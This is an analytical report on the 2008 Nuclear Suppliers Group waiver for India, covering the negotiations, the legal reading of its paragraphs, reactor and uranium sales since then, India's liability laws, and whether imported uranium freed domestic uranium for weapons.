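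During the night the American and Indian governments approached the remaining countries separately. *NSG waiver enables member states to provide India full civil nuclear cooperation* (Varadarajan, 2008) quotes an Indian official who said that the holdouts would be a problem as long as they stayed together, but that "none of them wanted to be the last man standing". Japan gave way first, followed by China, then Austria and Ireland, and finally New Zealand. The chair announced agreement just before noon on 6 September.

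Every member had a veto, but using it became harder as others dropped their objections. A country that held out alone would have had to answer to the United States, India, France, Russia and Britain for ending a three-year effort, instead of sharing the blame with five others. Indian officials had said they were not considering a third meeting, so a refusal that weekend might have ended the initiative. The small states were also defending a general principle, while the sponsors had strategic and commercial interests at stake and could raise the matter with heads of government.

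There is good evidence that they did so. Condoleezza Rice lobbied foreign officials by telephone during the meeting. The Dutch prime minister, Jan Peter Balkenende, and Verhagen each spoke several times with American, Indian and European counterparts. One European diplomat said his government had joined the consensus "very reluctantly" and that several countries had been "leaned on at the highest levels".

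It is much less clear what the Americans threatened or offered. WILPF, a women's peace organisation that opposed the waiver, quoted an allegation of "nasty threats" and intimidation, but its statement gives no example. Ireland's foreign minister, Micheál Martin, denied in a debate that his government had "capitulated", the Irish Examiner reported in *Martin denies capitulation in nuclear deal*. He also told the debate that Ireland had accepted the deal "reluctantly" after obtaining "demonstrable improvements", according to The Irish Times' *Higgins accuses Government of 'rolling over' on Indian nuclear deal*. Both pressure and concessions probably mattered, because the Netherlands and Norway shifted their positions after a change in the text, whereas Austria, Ireland and New Zealand gave way overnight, after India had approved the final draft.

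### China's conduct

China was not one of the six. Its leaders had assured Singh that China would not be a problem, according to an Indian official quoted in Dawn's *India disappointed by China's role*. China said little until 4 September. The six then asked several larger countries for help, and only China responded. In *Why China did what it did at NSG*, Varadarajan (2008) used interviews with delegates to reconstruct what happened next.

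China quietly supported proposals from the six and on 5 September suggested many small changes of its own. One would have let "other States", which delegates took to mean Pakistan, seek a similar exemption. Nearly every member, including the six, opposed it. As the group neared agreement, the Chinese asked for an adjournment to get instructions from Beijing. Other delegates doubted this explanation because it was already morning in Beijing when the meeting broke up at about 2 a.m.

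The Americans and Chinese held a long private meeting that evening. Around midnight two senior Chinese diplomats left the main room, though some of their colleagues stayed in the smaller talks. In the early hours India telephoned the Chinese ambassador in New Delhi and formally asked China to join the consensus, and Bush reportedly spoke to President Hu Jintao. China agreed a few hours before the final session and told India directly. Srivastava wrote that the Chinese delegation stayed away that day, but China made a statement after the decision, so he was probably mistaken.

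The participants disagreed about what China had wanted. A diplomat from one of the six countries thought China hoped for a delay long enough that India would walk away and the six would take the blame. A European diplomat from outside the six believed China was mainly annoyed that the Americans had not consulted it earlier. China's foreign minister, Yang Jiechi, said he was "shocked" by reports of obstruction and that China had settled its policy long before.

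Yang's account is hard to reconcile with the requests for more time. Annoyance would explain the delays and the midnight departure, but not the proposal about other states, which would have helped China's ally. That proposal is the best evidence that China had an aim of its own, though some delegates thought it was only another delaying tactic. Nobody showed that China was prepared to block the waiver alone, and China gave up when the other opponents' resistance was collapsing.

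### From the August draft to the final text

The IAEA published the decision in information circular INFCIRC/734. Germany had sent the text on 10 September, and a corrected version followed on 19 September, according to the IAEA's *Communication dated 10 September 2008 received from the Permanent Mission of Germany* (2008). The table compares the decision with the draft the United States presented in August.

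| Subject | American draft, August 2008 | Final text, 6 September 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| India's promises | Members "welcome" the efforts of India, a "contributing partner" | Members have "taken note" of voluntary steps |
| Separation of facilities | India decides to separate them | The same, "in accordance with its Separation Plan" |
| Reason for the exemption | "In view of the above" | "Based on the commitments and actions mentioned above", as India reiterated them on 5 September |
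| Enrichment and reprocessing | No specific mention in the conditions for exports | The group's existing rules of restraint apply |
| Reporting of exports | None | Members report approved transfers at each plenary |
| Consultation | Members keep in contact about the guidelines | Members also discuss the waiver itself, and must meet if one of them sees a need |
| Future changes to the guidelines | "Participation of India in the decisions" | "Consultations with India" |

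Most of the changes affect how the text describes India's promises, restate existing export rules or require members to share information. The change to the last row mattered to members who did not want a state outside both the group and the NPT to take part in the group's decisions. The duty to meet was the main gain for the six, although it fell well short of automatic suspension. They also failed to get a ban on enrichment and reprocessing exports, an end date or a scheduled vote on renewal.

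### What each paragraph permits

The first paragraph of the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *INFCIRC/734 (Corrected)* (2008) sets out aims, including the widest possible implementation of the NPT, and notes India's energy needs, but imposes no duties.

The second paragraph lists seven sets of steps that India has "voluntarily taken", from the separation plan to the test moratorium. These steps largely repeat India's promises of July 2005. The members took note of them, which put them on record but did not make them obligations. The moratorium remained "unilateral", and the text does not directly mention any future test.

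Paragraph 3 connects India's commitments to the exemption with the words "based on". This is stronger than "in view of", and a government can reasonably argue that the decision loses its basis if India abandons the commitments. But the text does not make the exemption conditional on India continuing to honour them. Indian officials also thought that the phrase about national positions weakened the connection, because it gave each supplier more room to judge India's conduct.

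Under paragraph 3(a) of the waiver, members "may transfer" trigger list items to India despite paragraphs 4(a), 4(b) and 4(c) of the guidelines. Paragraph 4(a) contained the full-scope safeguards condition. The other two contained the exceptions for safety and for old agreements, which India no longer needed. A supplier could now sell a new reactor, or fuel for Tarapur, without arguing over whether either exception applied. No supplier had to sell anything, and the guidelines still allowed each government to set stricter conditions.

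Items exported under the waiver must be "for peaceful purposes and for use in IAEA safeguarded civil nuclear facilities". An exporter may therefore send uranium to a reactor that India's separation plan lists as civil, once that reactor is under safeguards, but not to the eight power reactors that India kept off the list. The waiver does not restrict what India does in its other facilities or how it uses uranium from its own mines.

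Paragraph 3(a) leaves the rest of the guidelines in force. The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the version then in effect, under which India still had to promise not to use imported items for any nuclear explosive and to accept controls on re-exports. Under paragraph 10, suppliers should approve a transfer only when satisfied that it would not contribute to the proliferation of nuclear weapons. A government that believed imported fuel would free Indian uranium for bombs could cite this paragraph to refuse a sale, while another could consider only the safeguarded reactor and approve it.

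Paragraph 4(d), in which suppliers promise to move exempt supplies towards full-scope safeguards, also remained. The 2006 American draft expressly repeated this commitment for India, but India reportedly had that passage removed. Since transfers must satisfy "all other provisions" of the guidelines, the commitment arguably survived on a literal reading. India could reply that paragraph 4(d) mentions only the exceptions in 4(b) and 4(c), and so does not cover this kind of waiver.

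Sensitive exports remain subject to paragraphs 6 and 7. Suppliers should "exercise restraint" in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology, and should encourage buyers to accept multinational plants instead of national ones. If they sell an enrichment plant, the buyer should agree not to enrich uranium above 20 per cent without the supplier's consent. These rules already applied to every buyer, so mentioning them specifically reassured the objectors without adding a restriction. Ireland recorded its understanding that no member "currently intends" to transfer such technology to India, which did not rule out later transfers.

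Paragraph 3(b) gives similar permission for dual-use goods. Under 3(c), members must tell each other at every plenary about the trigger list transfers to India they have approved, but they need not seek agreement beforehand. They are also invited to share information about their bilateral agreements. Other members can therefore question a sale, though often only after the exporter has approved it.

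The chair consults India under paragraphs 3(d) and 4 and informs the members of the results. Paragraph 4 concerns changes to the guidelines, which India had promised to follow. The chair must ask for India's views on a change, but India has no vote and cannot block it. If India dislikes the outcome, it can threaten not to apply the new rule. The text implies this by saying that consultations will "facilitate" India's implementation.

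### If India tested a weapon

If India tested a weapon made with plutonium from a reactor outside safeguards, any member that thought the test required consultations could make the whole group meet under paragraph 3(e). The text sets no deadline for that meeting, whereas the guidelines require a special plenary within a month if the IAEA's board finds that a buyer has failed to comply with its safeguards obligations.

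The members would then follow paragraph 16 of the guidelines, which calls for prompt consultations when a supplier believes a buyer has violated an understanding resulting from the guidelines, "particularly in the case of an explosion of a nuclear device". They would first have to establish what had happened and whether it was a violation. India could argue that it had used no imported material and had broken no legal promise, because its moratorium was voluntary. Its critics could answer that paragraph 16 mentions explosions and that the members had based the waiver on the moratorium.

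During the talks, each supplier "should also consider suspending" trigger list exports. A government could decide to continue exporting, although it should avoid undermining measures that other suppliers might take. After the talks, the members should agree on a response, which could include ending exports. Agreement requires consensus, so a single member, such as Russia, could block a collective cut-off even if the other 44 supported it.

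Under the six states' proposal, a test would have automatically suspended the exemption, and resuming trade would have required every member's consent. The final text instead requires every member's consent for the whole group to stop trading. One supplier friendly to India could therefore keep the exemption in force, just as New Zealand alone could have kept the old condition in force before 6 September.

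Each government can still stop its own exports immediately, and its law may require it to. American law would end US exports unless the president intervened and Congress allowed him to. The Dutch government told parliament that it would consider the basis for cooperation gone. New Zealand expected the exemption to become "null and void", and Japan said that "the logical consequence is to terminate trade". These statements have political weight, but they do not bind other suppliers. New Zealand, Ireland and Austria, which held out longest, had no reactor industry whose exports they could stop. A cut-off would hurt India much more if Russia and France took part, but they had refused to commit themselves.

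India's reason for testing might also divide the suppliers. When members consult, they are to take account of "relevant international commitments or bilateral agreements with India". If China or Pakistan had tested first, India could cite the clause in its agreement with the United States about a changed security environment. The waiver does not specify whether that would be a valid excuse. Members that disagreed with India could cite the national statements and the moratorium.

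### Two accounts of the same text

Mukherjee (2008), in *Statement by Minister of External Affairs Mr. Pranab Mukherjee*, called the decision a "clean waiver" that fully met India's expectations. Singh (2008), in *Statement by Prime Minister Dr. Manmohan Singh on the Nuclear Suppliers Group*, welcomed the end of the "technology denial regime". India could point out in support that it had not signed the NPT or the test ban treaty, had accepted no automatic penalty and had kept its military facilities closed.

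The objectors also described gains. Goff said India's statement had addressed New Zealand's concerns "to a significant degree", and that members could raise questions about how the exemption was working. Verhagen considered the result positive overall because the decision referred to India's promises. He told parliament that most other members would also end cooperation if India broke those promises. This was a prediction, and he could not cite any clause requiring them to do so.

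Kimball (2008), the head of the Arms Control Association, called the decision "a nonproliferation disaster of historic proportions", but he also denied that India had won an unconditional waiver. He expected nearly all suppliers to stop trading after an Indian nuclear test because of the link in paragraph 3 and statements by several governments. Germany had gone further and said it expected India to stop producing material for weapons. The waiver's text gives suppliers a reason to stop trading but does not require them to, so Kimball's forecast may be right but depends on policies that can change.

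Lewis thought the two sides held incompatible beliefs. India believed it had secured the fuel reserve and market access that would soften the consequences of a test, while members of the group believed they could isolate India again if it tested. The vague wording had made agreement possible by postponing that dispute. The Indian government later told Parliament that the waiver contained "reciprocal commitments and actions by both sides". It was insisting that suppliers owed India full cooperation. But if the commitments are reciprocal, a supplier can also argue that an Indian test would release it from its commitments.

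## Who has sold reactors and uranium to India since 2008?

Four days after the NSG's decision, India's foreign secretary, Shivshankar Menon, wrote the letter that raised the prospect of India buying at least 10,000 megawatts of American reactors. India's total nuclear capacity was then less than half that. By August 2026 the country had 24 reactors with a capacity of 8,780 megawatts, according to the Press Information Bureau (2026), the Indian government's news service. Russia is building four reactors in India, but no American or French company has sold the country one since the waiver.

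### Reactors promised and reactors built

In October 2009 India named two sites for American reactors. In June 2012 the American manufacturer Westinghouse signed a memorandum with the state-owned Nuclear Power Corporation of India (NPCIL), which runs the country's power reactors. They agreed only to negotiate a further agreement on licensing and site preparation, according to the Congressional Research Service. In September 2026 Westinghouse was still discussing six reactors at Kovvada, in Andhra Pradesh. The authorities had acquired about 190 acres there to rehouse people, but no reactor was under construction. Westinghouse's country director said the company would "aspire" to have 18 reactors in India by 2047, as reported in Business Today's *Westinghouse plans 18 nuclear power plants in India by 2047*.

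France signed a cooperation agreement with India on 30 September 2008, a day before the US Senate voted on the American one. In February 2009 NPCIL and Areva, a French state-controlled company, declared their "willingness to build up to six" reactors, and in December 2010 they signed a framework agreement for the first two. They never began construction at the site, Jaitapur in Maharashtra. On 25 September 2026 the French utility EDF was discussing the "possible deployment" of its reactors with Indian officials, according to *EDF discusses EPR nuclear reactor deployment in India with power ministry* (Keshari, 2026).

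Russia signed its own agreement on 5 December 2008 and had an advantage because it was already building at Kudankulam. It has since started building four more 1,000-megawatt reactors there. In September 2026, a Rosatom executive said in Business Standard's *Russia's Rosatom offers nuclear power plants to India for 100 GW target* (2026), "We are the only foreign company constructing a nuclear power plant in India."

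| Supplier | Reactors planned | Firm orders | Finished | Under construction, late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States | Six at Kovvada | None | None | None |
| France | Six at Jaitapur | None, only a framework agreement | None | None |
| Russia | Six at Kudankulam | Six | Two | Four |

Russia sold India the two finished Russian reactors under a 1988 agreement, and only the other four needed the waiver. The first two joined the grid in 2013 and 2016, according to Indian Defense News' *India’s Nuclear Surge* (2026). World Nuclear News' *Fuel manufactured for Kudankulam 4's initial loading* (2026) reports that Russia has made the fuel to start one of the other four, Kudankulam 4. None of the four had entered commercial operation by the beginning of December 2026, so eighteen years after the waiver, India had no working reactors imported under it.

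India built most of its new capacity itself. The Indian Express' *NPCIL begins fuel loading at RAPP-8, advancing India's nuclear push* (2026) counts nine reactors under construction. Four are at Kudankulam, and the other five are Indian heavy water reactors of 700 megawatts each. One of these, Rajasthan 8, started its first chain reaction on 30 November 2026. Once it enters service, India will have 9,480 megawatts of nuclear capacity, according to IANS's *Unit-8 of Rajasthan Atomic Power Plant achieves first criticality* (2026). The government had once planned to have 10,000 megawatts by 2000.

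### The liability law of 2010

In most countries with nuclear power, the company that operates a plant is solely responsible for compensating the victims of an accident, even if someone else was at fault, and the law caps what it must pay. A manufacturer of pumps or reactor vessels therefore doesn't need to insure itself against a nuclear disaster.

India's parliament departed from this model in August 2010, when it passed the Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage Act. Many Indians remembered Bhopal, where gas from an American-owned pesticide plant had killed thousands of people in 1984. Under the Act the operator still paid the victims first, up to 15 billion rupees. Section 17(b) let it recover the money from a supplier whose defective equipment or poor service had caused the accident, even if their contract did not provide for this. For instance, if a hidden flaw in an American valve caused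 an accident years after delivery, NPCIL could claim against the manufacturer.

The claim would presumably have been limited to what the operator had paid, a small sum compared with the price of a large reactor. Suppliers still considered the risk commercially unacceptable, according to *Back in Play*, an analysis from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington. They were used to facing no such claims, and Indian courts had never ruled on how far the new ones could extend.

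The United States spent years trying to fix the problems created by India's liability Act. In October 2010 India signed the Convention on Supplementary Compensation, a treaty that channels liability to the operator and gives its members access to a common compensation fund. The chairman of India's Atomic Energy Commission argued that the Act was compatible with the convention, but many observers disagreed. India issued detailed regulations in November 2011, but the US State Department said it still considered the problem unresolved. In 2015 the Obama administration backed an insurance pool for nuclear liability. According to CSIS, the pool failed to attract companies because they worried about the cost of the insurance and thought they would remain exposed to liability. India became a full party to the convention in 2016 without changing its own law.

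Liability cannot be the whole explanation, because Russia had the same complaint. President Dmitry Medvedev raised it in December 2010, and in March 2012 the Russian ambassador indicated that the two countries had still not settled it, but Russia built the reactors anyway. With its government's backing, a state company can accept a risk that a private manufacturer would refuse, but Areva was also state-controlled and sold India no reactors.

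Price was the other obstacle. Menon's letter had made any American contract depend on a "viable tariff regime" for the electricity, and imported reactors have had trouble meeting that condition. According to The Indian Express' *Govt pitch to US nuclear mission*, Jaitapur stalled over the expected cost of its power as well as liability, and Areva had financial problems. Westinghouse went through bankruptcy in 2017 and 2018. Keshari (2026) reports in *Industry seeks transparent, predictable tariff framework for nuclear power* that NPCIL sells power from its own designs for an average of about 4 rupees per kilowatt-hour and that foreign technology costs more. CSIS puts the price in recent Indian auctions for solar power with storage at 3.1 to 3.5 rupees. An American or French reactor would therefore have been hard to sell in India even under an ordinary liability law.

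### The SHANTI Act and the talks of 2026

In December 2025 India replaced the 2010 law with the Sustainable Harnessing and Advancement of Nuclear Energy for Transforming India (SHANTI) Act. The Act ended the state monopoly on nuclear power stations and changed who pays after an accident.

| | 2010 law | SHANTI Act |
|---|---|---|
| When the operator can recover money from a supplier | If the contract allows it, if the supplier's equipment or services were defective, or if someone caused the accident deliberately | If the contract allows it, or if someone caused the accident deliberately |
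| Most that an operator pays | 15 billion rupees for a large plant | From 1 billion rupees for the smallest plants to 30 billion for the largest |
| Who may build and run power reactors | State companies | State and private companies |

The government pays compensation above the operator's cap, up to an overall limit of 300 million special drawing rights (the International Monetary Fund's unit of account), according to the Indian law firm Shardul Amarchand Mangaldas (2025). That is roughly 400 million dollars, while compensation after the Fukushima accident in Japan ran to tens of billions. CSIS welcomed the change for suppliers but warned that the caps might be too low for a catastrophe, and proposed a special government fund to cover the rest.

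The Wire's *Modi's SHANTI Bill Promises Peace for Nuclear Suppliers* objected that the bill shielded manufacturers of defective equipment from liability and kept accident claims out of the civil courts. The criticism is fair about who bears the risk. The old law gave an Indian operator, and so indirectly the Indian taxpayer, a way to recover money from a careless foreign supplier. An operator can still write this right into a contract, but a supplier with enough bargaining power will refuse.

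The Act quickly revived interest. In May 2026 an American industry delegation met Indian ministers. In July the Naveen Jindal Group, an Indian conglomerate that wants to build about 18,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity, was talking to both EDF and Westinghouse, according to The Pioneer's *Naveen Jindal Group in nuclear talks with US, French firms* (2026). Neither supplier had announced a firm order by the end of September. One reason may be that the government published draft rules under the Act only in August, and few companies would sign a reactor contract before knowing the final terms.

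Even Russia's next sale, of large and small reactors at a new site, was not yet certain. Alexei Likhachev, the head of Rosatom, said that the documents were ready and that he hoped India would approve them at the next intergovernmental contacts, after which the two sides would sign. RIA Novosti's *Россия и Индия договорились о сооружении АЭС большой и малой мощности* (2026) nevertheless announced in its headline on 1 December that the two countries had agreed.

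The Indian government wants 100,000 megawatts of nuclear capacity by 2047. To reach that, India would have to add more than 4,000 megawatts a year from 2027, up from an average of about 250 since 2007. CSIS recommends a lower target, because renewable energy is cheaper and quicker to build. Much of the expansion might not involve foreign reactor makers. An executive with the American delegation told The Indian Express that foreign collaboration could largely be limited to small modular reactors for now, because of the cost of large imported ones. An Indian official had earlier said the country needed foreign capital more than foreign technology.

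### Uranium by country

Uranium sales began in December 2008, when Areva agreed to supply 300 tonnes. Contracts with Russia and Kazakhstan followed within months. India imported 18,842.6 tonnes of uranium in various forms between the financial years 2008–09 and 2024–25, according to Daily Excelsior's *India imported over 18,842 MTs of uranium from 2008-09 to 2024-25* (2026). Two government answers to parliament, the Department of Atomic Energy's *Agreement for Supply of Uranium* (2014) and *Uranium Imports* (2025), break down about a quarter of this total by country.

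| Supplier | Tonnes, April 2011 to March 2014 | Tonnes, from April 2020 to the answer of March 2025 | Latest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kazakhstan | 1,212.5 | 999.8 | Contract approved in 2026, quantity secret |
| Canada | None | 1,000.5 | Contract for nearly 22 million pounds, 2027–35 |
| Russia | 888.0 | None listed | Lifetime fuel for Kudankulam |
| Uzbekistan | None | 600 | Long-term framework, August 2026 |
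| France | None (300 tonnes earlier) | None | None |
| Australia | None | None | Export arrangement of July 2026, no sales contract |

The later answer evidently leaves out the enriched fuel that Russia makes for Kudankulam, so the table understates Russia's share. It also omits most of an earlier Canadian contract. Canada had stopped nuclear exports to India after the 1974 test. The two countries signed a new cooperation agreement in June 2010, and in 2015 the Canadian mining company Cameco agreed to sell India 3,000 tonnes of uranium, as IndiaSpend's *Can Modi’s Nuclear Deal Clean Up India’s Air?* (2015) reported.

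The contract that Cameco (2026) announced in March 2026 is nearly three times as large. The company will deliver nearly 22 million pounds of uranium ore concentrate from 2027 to 2035. The concentrate is about 85 per cent uranium by weight, so it contains roughly 8,500 tonnes of uranium. Cameco estimated the contract's value at 2.6 billion Canadian dollars using the market price at the end of February. India will pay market-related prices, so the final sum could be quite different.

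The Kazakh contract may be larger still. Kazatomprom, the Kazakh state mining company, needed its shareholders' approval because the deal was worth more than half the book value of its assets (Kazatomprom, 2026). They approved it in April. The company has kept the price, quantity and delivery dates confidential, according to The Northern Miner's *Kazatomprom signs uranium supply deal with India*.

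In March 2025 the Department of Atomic Energy estimated that India's safeguarded heavy water reactors, including proposed ones, would need about 9,000 tonnes of imported uranium from 2025 to 2033. If Cameco delivers equal amounts every year, it will have supplied about 6,600 tonnes by the end of 2033. With the Kazakh contract, India has very probably bought more than the department estimated it would need.

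India has imported more uranium than it needed before. From 2011 to 2014 it imported about 700 tonnes of natural uranium a year, while the heavy water reactors on its civil list could have used only around 300, estimated by the same method as its earlier shortage. It imported 2,000 tonnes in 2020–21 and none in the next two years. World Nuclear News' *Indian minister provides uranium, construction updates* reports that the government confirmed it keeps a reserve for these reactors. The reserve protects India against price rises as well as embargoes. Imported uranium cost India 6 million rupees a tonne in 2020–21 and 18.2 million in 2024–25.

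The imports ended the fuel shortage that had left India's reactors running at half capacity. Reactors using imported fuel generated 3,704 million kilowatt-hours in 2009–10 and 39,180 million in 2024–25. Perhaps a third of the later figure came from the two exempt reactors at Kudankulam, which Russia could have fuelled without the waiver. Outlook Business' *India aims to expand nuclear capacity* (2026) reports that 16 reactors, with a combined capacity of 6,380 megawatts, were under safeguards and running on imported fuel by April 2026. That is almost three-quarters of India's capacity. The 16 must include some of the new 700-megawatt reactors, because the 14 reactors on the separation plan have a smaller total capacity. India has therefore opened reactors to inspection that the plan did not cover, presumably to get access to foreign fuel.

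### Different conditions in different capitals

Once the NSG had lifted the common condition, each government decided what else to ask of India. Russia asked for little. In February 2009 Medvedev amended the decree that had required full-scope safeguards, so that Russian companies could supply any Indian facility under IAEA safeguards. In December 2009 the two countries initialled an agreement that gave India advance consent to reprocess spent Russian fuel and committed Russia to keep supplying fuel even if the agreement ended. The United States had refused to give India a similar assurance.

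American exporters had to wait longer because the US law of October 2008 allowed export licences only after the president had certified that India's safeguards agreement was in force and that its list of civil facilities matched the separation plan. President Barack Obama did so in February 2010, 17 months after the waiver, by which time Areva and the Russian fuel company TVEL already had contracts. India could reprocess American fuel only in new plants built for the purpose and open to IAEA inspectors. The United States also wanted assurances about where its technology would go inside India. By June 2012 India had given these for several state-owned bodies but not for private companies.

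Australia took the longest to permit uranium exports to India. The two countries signed an agreement in 2014, which entered into force in November 2015. The Australian parliament's treaties committee recommended that sales begin only after India had met conditions on its nuclear regulator, routine inspections and plans for dismantling old reactors. Parliament passed a law on the transfers in 2016, but the two governments did not sign the administrative arrangement that permits exports until July 2026, according to World Nuclear News' *Australia agrees to export uranium to India* (2026). Australian mining companies may now negotiate with Indian buyers, but they had announced no contract by September.

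Australia lost sales because of the delay, but it did not leave India short of fuel, since India could use uranium from Kazakhstan or Canada instead. After the waiver, a supplier acting alone could impose conditions only on its own exports. Before 2008, the group's common rule had prevented India from turning to another member when one refused to supply it, except for Russia's disputed fuel for Tarapur.

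### Who gained

The United States did most of the diplomatic work, but other countries made the sales. India's Department of Atomic Energy dates its uranium imports from the signing of the American agreement in October 2008, but every supplier it lists is French, Russian, Kazakh or Uzbek. The waiver applied to all members of the group at once, so the United States could not reserve the market for its own companies. It had only Menon's letter, which committed India to talks.

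Russia gained the most from reactor sales, though others had led the campaign for the waiver, which it supported. It received orders for four reactors and a contract, agreed in 2024, to fuel its reactors at Kudankulam for as long as they run. Kazakhstan and Canada gained a long-term customer for their uranium. India gained more than any of them because it could choose between suppliers and fill its uranium reserves, and for 15 years it kept a liability law that foreign companies disliked.

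The waiver has worked out poorly for the United States commercially, although the SHANTI Act gives its companies another chance. But the Bush administration's main aim was a strategic partnership with India, and reactor orders are not a measure of whether it achieved that.

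## Did imported uranium help India make more weapon material?

Critics of the waiver warned that every tonne of uranium India imported for electricity would free a tonne of its own for weapons. Imports probably did free Indian uranium, though less than a tonne for each tonne imported. Published estimates do not show that India used this uranium to make extra weapon material, but such production might not show up in them.

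### The substitution argument

Henry Sokolski was the first to argue that imported uranium would help India make more weapon material, according to *Atoms for War* (Tellis 2006), which tries at length to refute the claim. Tellis quotes Joseph Cirincione of the Center for American Progress and Daryl Kimball of the Arms Control Association, who both warned that India might go from making six to ten bombs a year to making several dozen. Sam Nunn, a former US senator, argued more cautiously that India would no longer have to choose between using its scarce uranium for electricity and for weapons.

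India has made its weapon-grade plutonium mainly in two research reactors, CIRUS and the larger Dhruva. Its power reactors normally produce reactor-grade plutonium, a mixture of isotopes that is less suitable for weapons but usable in them. A power reactor can also be run to make weapon-grade plutonium, but the reactor then uses several times as much uranium and generates much less electricity. The critics were mainly concerned about the eight heavy water power reactors that India kept outside safeguards.

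In September 2006, the International Panel on Fissile Materials (IPFM), a group of independent experts, published the most detailed early study, *Fissile Materials in South Asia and the Implications of the U.S.-India Nuclear Deal* (Mian, Nayyar and colleagues, 2006). The study estimated how much additional weapon-grade plutonium the eight reactors could make if India imported uranium for the others, and it assessed the breeder reactor under construction at Kalpakkam.

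R. Rajaraman, an Indian physicist and one of the study's four authors, updated the figures two years later in *Estimates of India's Fissile Material Stocks* (2008). He calculated that the eight reactors would discharge about 1.14 tonnes of reactor-grade plutonium a year in their spent fuel. Without the deal, 16 reactors would have remained outside safeguards and discharged about 2 tonnes a year. The second figure assumes that India could have fuelled all 16 without imports, which it could not do at the time, so the comparison makes the deal look better than it should.

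Tellis also disputed the charge that freeing up uranium for weapons would violate Article I of the NPT. He argued that the treaty explicitly allows safeguarded exports to states like India, and that no government had treated earlier fuel sales to India as help with its weapons. He added that if freeing up a resource counted as assistance, selling India oil or clean coal technology would also be illegal.

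His legal argument was stronger because decades of practice supported it. But much of that practice concerned enriched fuel for Tarapur, which freed up little Indian uranium. Natural uranium for a heavy water reactor is a much closer substitute for the uranium used in the weapon reactors, so the precedents are weak evidence about the practical effect of these imports.

### A uranium balance

Published figures from 2006 and 2008 allow a rough comparison of India's uranium supply and use. Rajaraman put production at 250 to 300 tonnes a year. On his assumptions, CIRUS and Dhruva together used about 36 tonnes a year, and Dhruva alone would use 21 after CIRUS closed in 2010. Tellis estimated how much uranium each heavy water power reactor would need at 73 per cent of capacity. The table includes the reactors he listed as operating or under construction.

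| Natural uranium, tonnes a year | Without imports | With imports |
|---|---|---|
| Indian production | 250–300 | 250–300 |
| Needed by the weapon reactors | 36 | 21 |
| Needed by power reactors outside safeguards | 330 | 330 |
| Needed from Indian mines by power reactors on the civil list | 270 | 0 |
| Shortfall in Indian uranium | 335–385 | 50–100 |

Imports cover the 270 tonnes of uranium a year that India's civil reactors need, but they could free less than that for weapons, because India could not have supplied the full amount itself. After the weapon reactors had taken their 36 tonnes, only 214 to 264 tonnes would have been left for power reactors that needed about 600. If India had divided this in proportion to need, the civil reactors would have received some 95 to 120 tonnes, which is all that imports could release. The other 150 tonnes or more of imported fuel would generate electricity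 that India could not otherwise have produced.

Even with imports, Indian mines would have produced 50 to 100 tonnes a year less uranium than Dhruva and the eight power reactors outside safeguards needed. India could therefore have used all the domestic uranium that imports freed up to generate electricity in those power reactors, without adding anything to its weapon programme.

India would also have produced about the same amount of unsafeguarded reactor-grade plutonium in either case. Most Indian uranium went into unsafeguarded reactors before the waiver and still would afterwards, though there would be fewer of these reactors. The imports would therefore increase India's weapon material only if India used its own uranium differently.

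CIRUS and Dhruva turned 36 tonnes of uranium into about 32 kilograms of weapon-grade plutonium a year. At that ratio, another 100 tonnes would have yielded about 90 kilograms if India had used it all for weapons, nearly quadrupling production. That is enough for 18 weapons at the 5 kilograms each that Rajaraman assumed, fewer than the several dozen a year the critics predicted. Dhruva could not have used so much uranium, so India would have had to use its power reactors or build new ones.

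The balance leaves out the uranium that India enriches, mostly for submarine fuel. According to IPFM's *Countries* page on India, it had about 5.7 tonnes of highly enriched uranium at the start of 2024, give or take 2 tonnes, if the average enrichment is 30 per cent. Making that much would have taken roughly 400 tonnes of natural uranium since about 1990, or an average of some 12 tonnes a year. India has expanded its enrichment plant, so it probably uses more now, which would make the shortfall larger.

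The result depends most on how much uranium India mines. On these figures, India would have a surplus once it mined more than about 350 tonnes a year. It could then expand its weapon programme without taking fuel from any power station, and the imports would have made that possible much sooner.

### Was the weapon programme short of uranium?

Tellis argued that the weapon programme needed so little uranium that imports made no difference. He put its needs at 31 to 38 tonnes a year, compared with 478 tonnes for the heavy water power reactors then in operation. Rajaraman's figures lead to a similar conclusion, because the weapon reactors used only about an eighth of the uranium India mined. The government could keep them running by supplying them first, while the power stations got less than they needed.

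The history also supports Tellis on this point. Indians familiar with the programme told him that India had roughly doubled its production of weapon-grade plutonium after the 1998 tests, years before it could import uranium freely. India closed the CIRUS reactor from 1997 to 2003 because it was ageing. India also separated much less weapon-grade plutonium than its reprocessing plants could handle, and Tellis concluded that it was choosing to limit its arsenal. Inefficiency probably also contributed, and Rajaraman noted reports that two of the plants were running at very low capacity.

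Pakistan's experience supports the same conclusion. It built a large arsenal while mining only an estimated 40 tonnes of uranium a year, so a country with a modest arsenal and enough production reactors can apparently manage with a small mine.

The argument is less convincing for a much larger programme. Tellis reached his figure of more than 2,000 additional weapons by assuming that the eight unsafeguarded power reactors would partly switch to producing weapon material. His figures imply that those reactors would then use about 800 tonnes of uranium a year while all eight were running, around three times what India was mining. He acknowledged that mining and milling were bottlenecks and expected India to fix them within several years. Until then, expanding the weapon programme on that scale would have shut down much of India's nuclear electricity supply.

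Nunn was therefore right that imports would spare India a choice, though India would face that choice only if it wanted many more weapons than it was building. Rajaraman took a position between Tellis and the critics. He found the critics' claim "not completely convincing" but accepted that India could in principle use the released uranium to make more weapon-grade plutonium. He did not expect India to do so, partly because its power reactors could not change fuel quickly enough.

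Rajaraman was more concerned about the Kalpakkam breeder, which he expected to start in 2010. If India used it for weapons, he expected production of weapon-grade plutonium to rise from 32 kilograms a year to about 167, even after CIRUS closed. The extra plutonium would come from uranium left over from reprocessing, which India had plenty of, so imports would make no difference. Only a stricter deal that put the breeder under safeguards could have prevented this increase.

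The breeder was about 16 years late. According to IPFM, India announced in March 2024 that it had begun loading fuel. South Asian Voices (2026), an online policy magazine, reported in June 2026 that the reactor had achieved a self-sustaining chain reaction. The breeder cannot have contributed to India's arsenal so far.

### Indian and Pakistani arsenals since 2008

Neither government publishes how many warheads or how much weapon material it has. Outside analysts estimate the material from the size and operating history of the reactors, and the warheads partly from the missiles and aircraft that could carry them. The latest figures in the table come from *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of SIPRI's yearbook.

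| | Around the time of the waiver | Latest estimate |
|---|---|---|
| India: warheads | Material for 65–91 (2006) | About 190 (January 2026) |
| India: separated weapon-grade plutonium | At most 0.55 tonnes (2008) | 0.73 ± 0.17 tonnes (start of 2025) |
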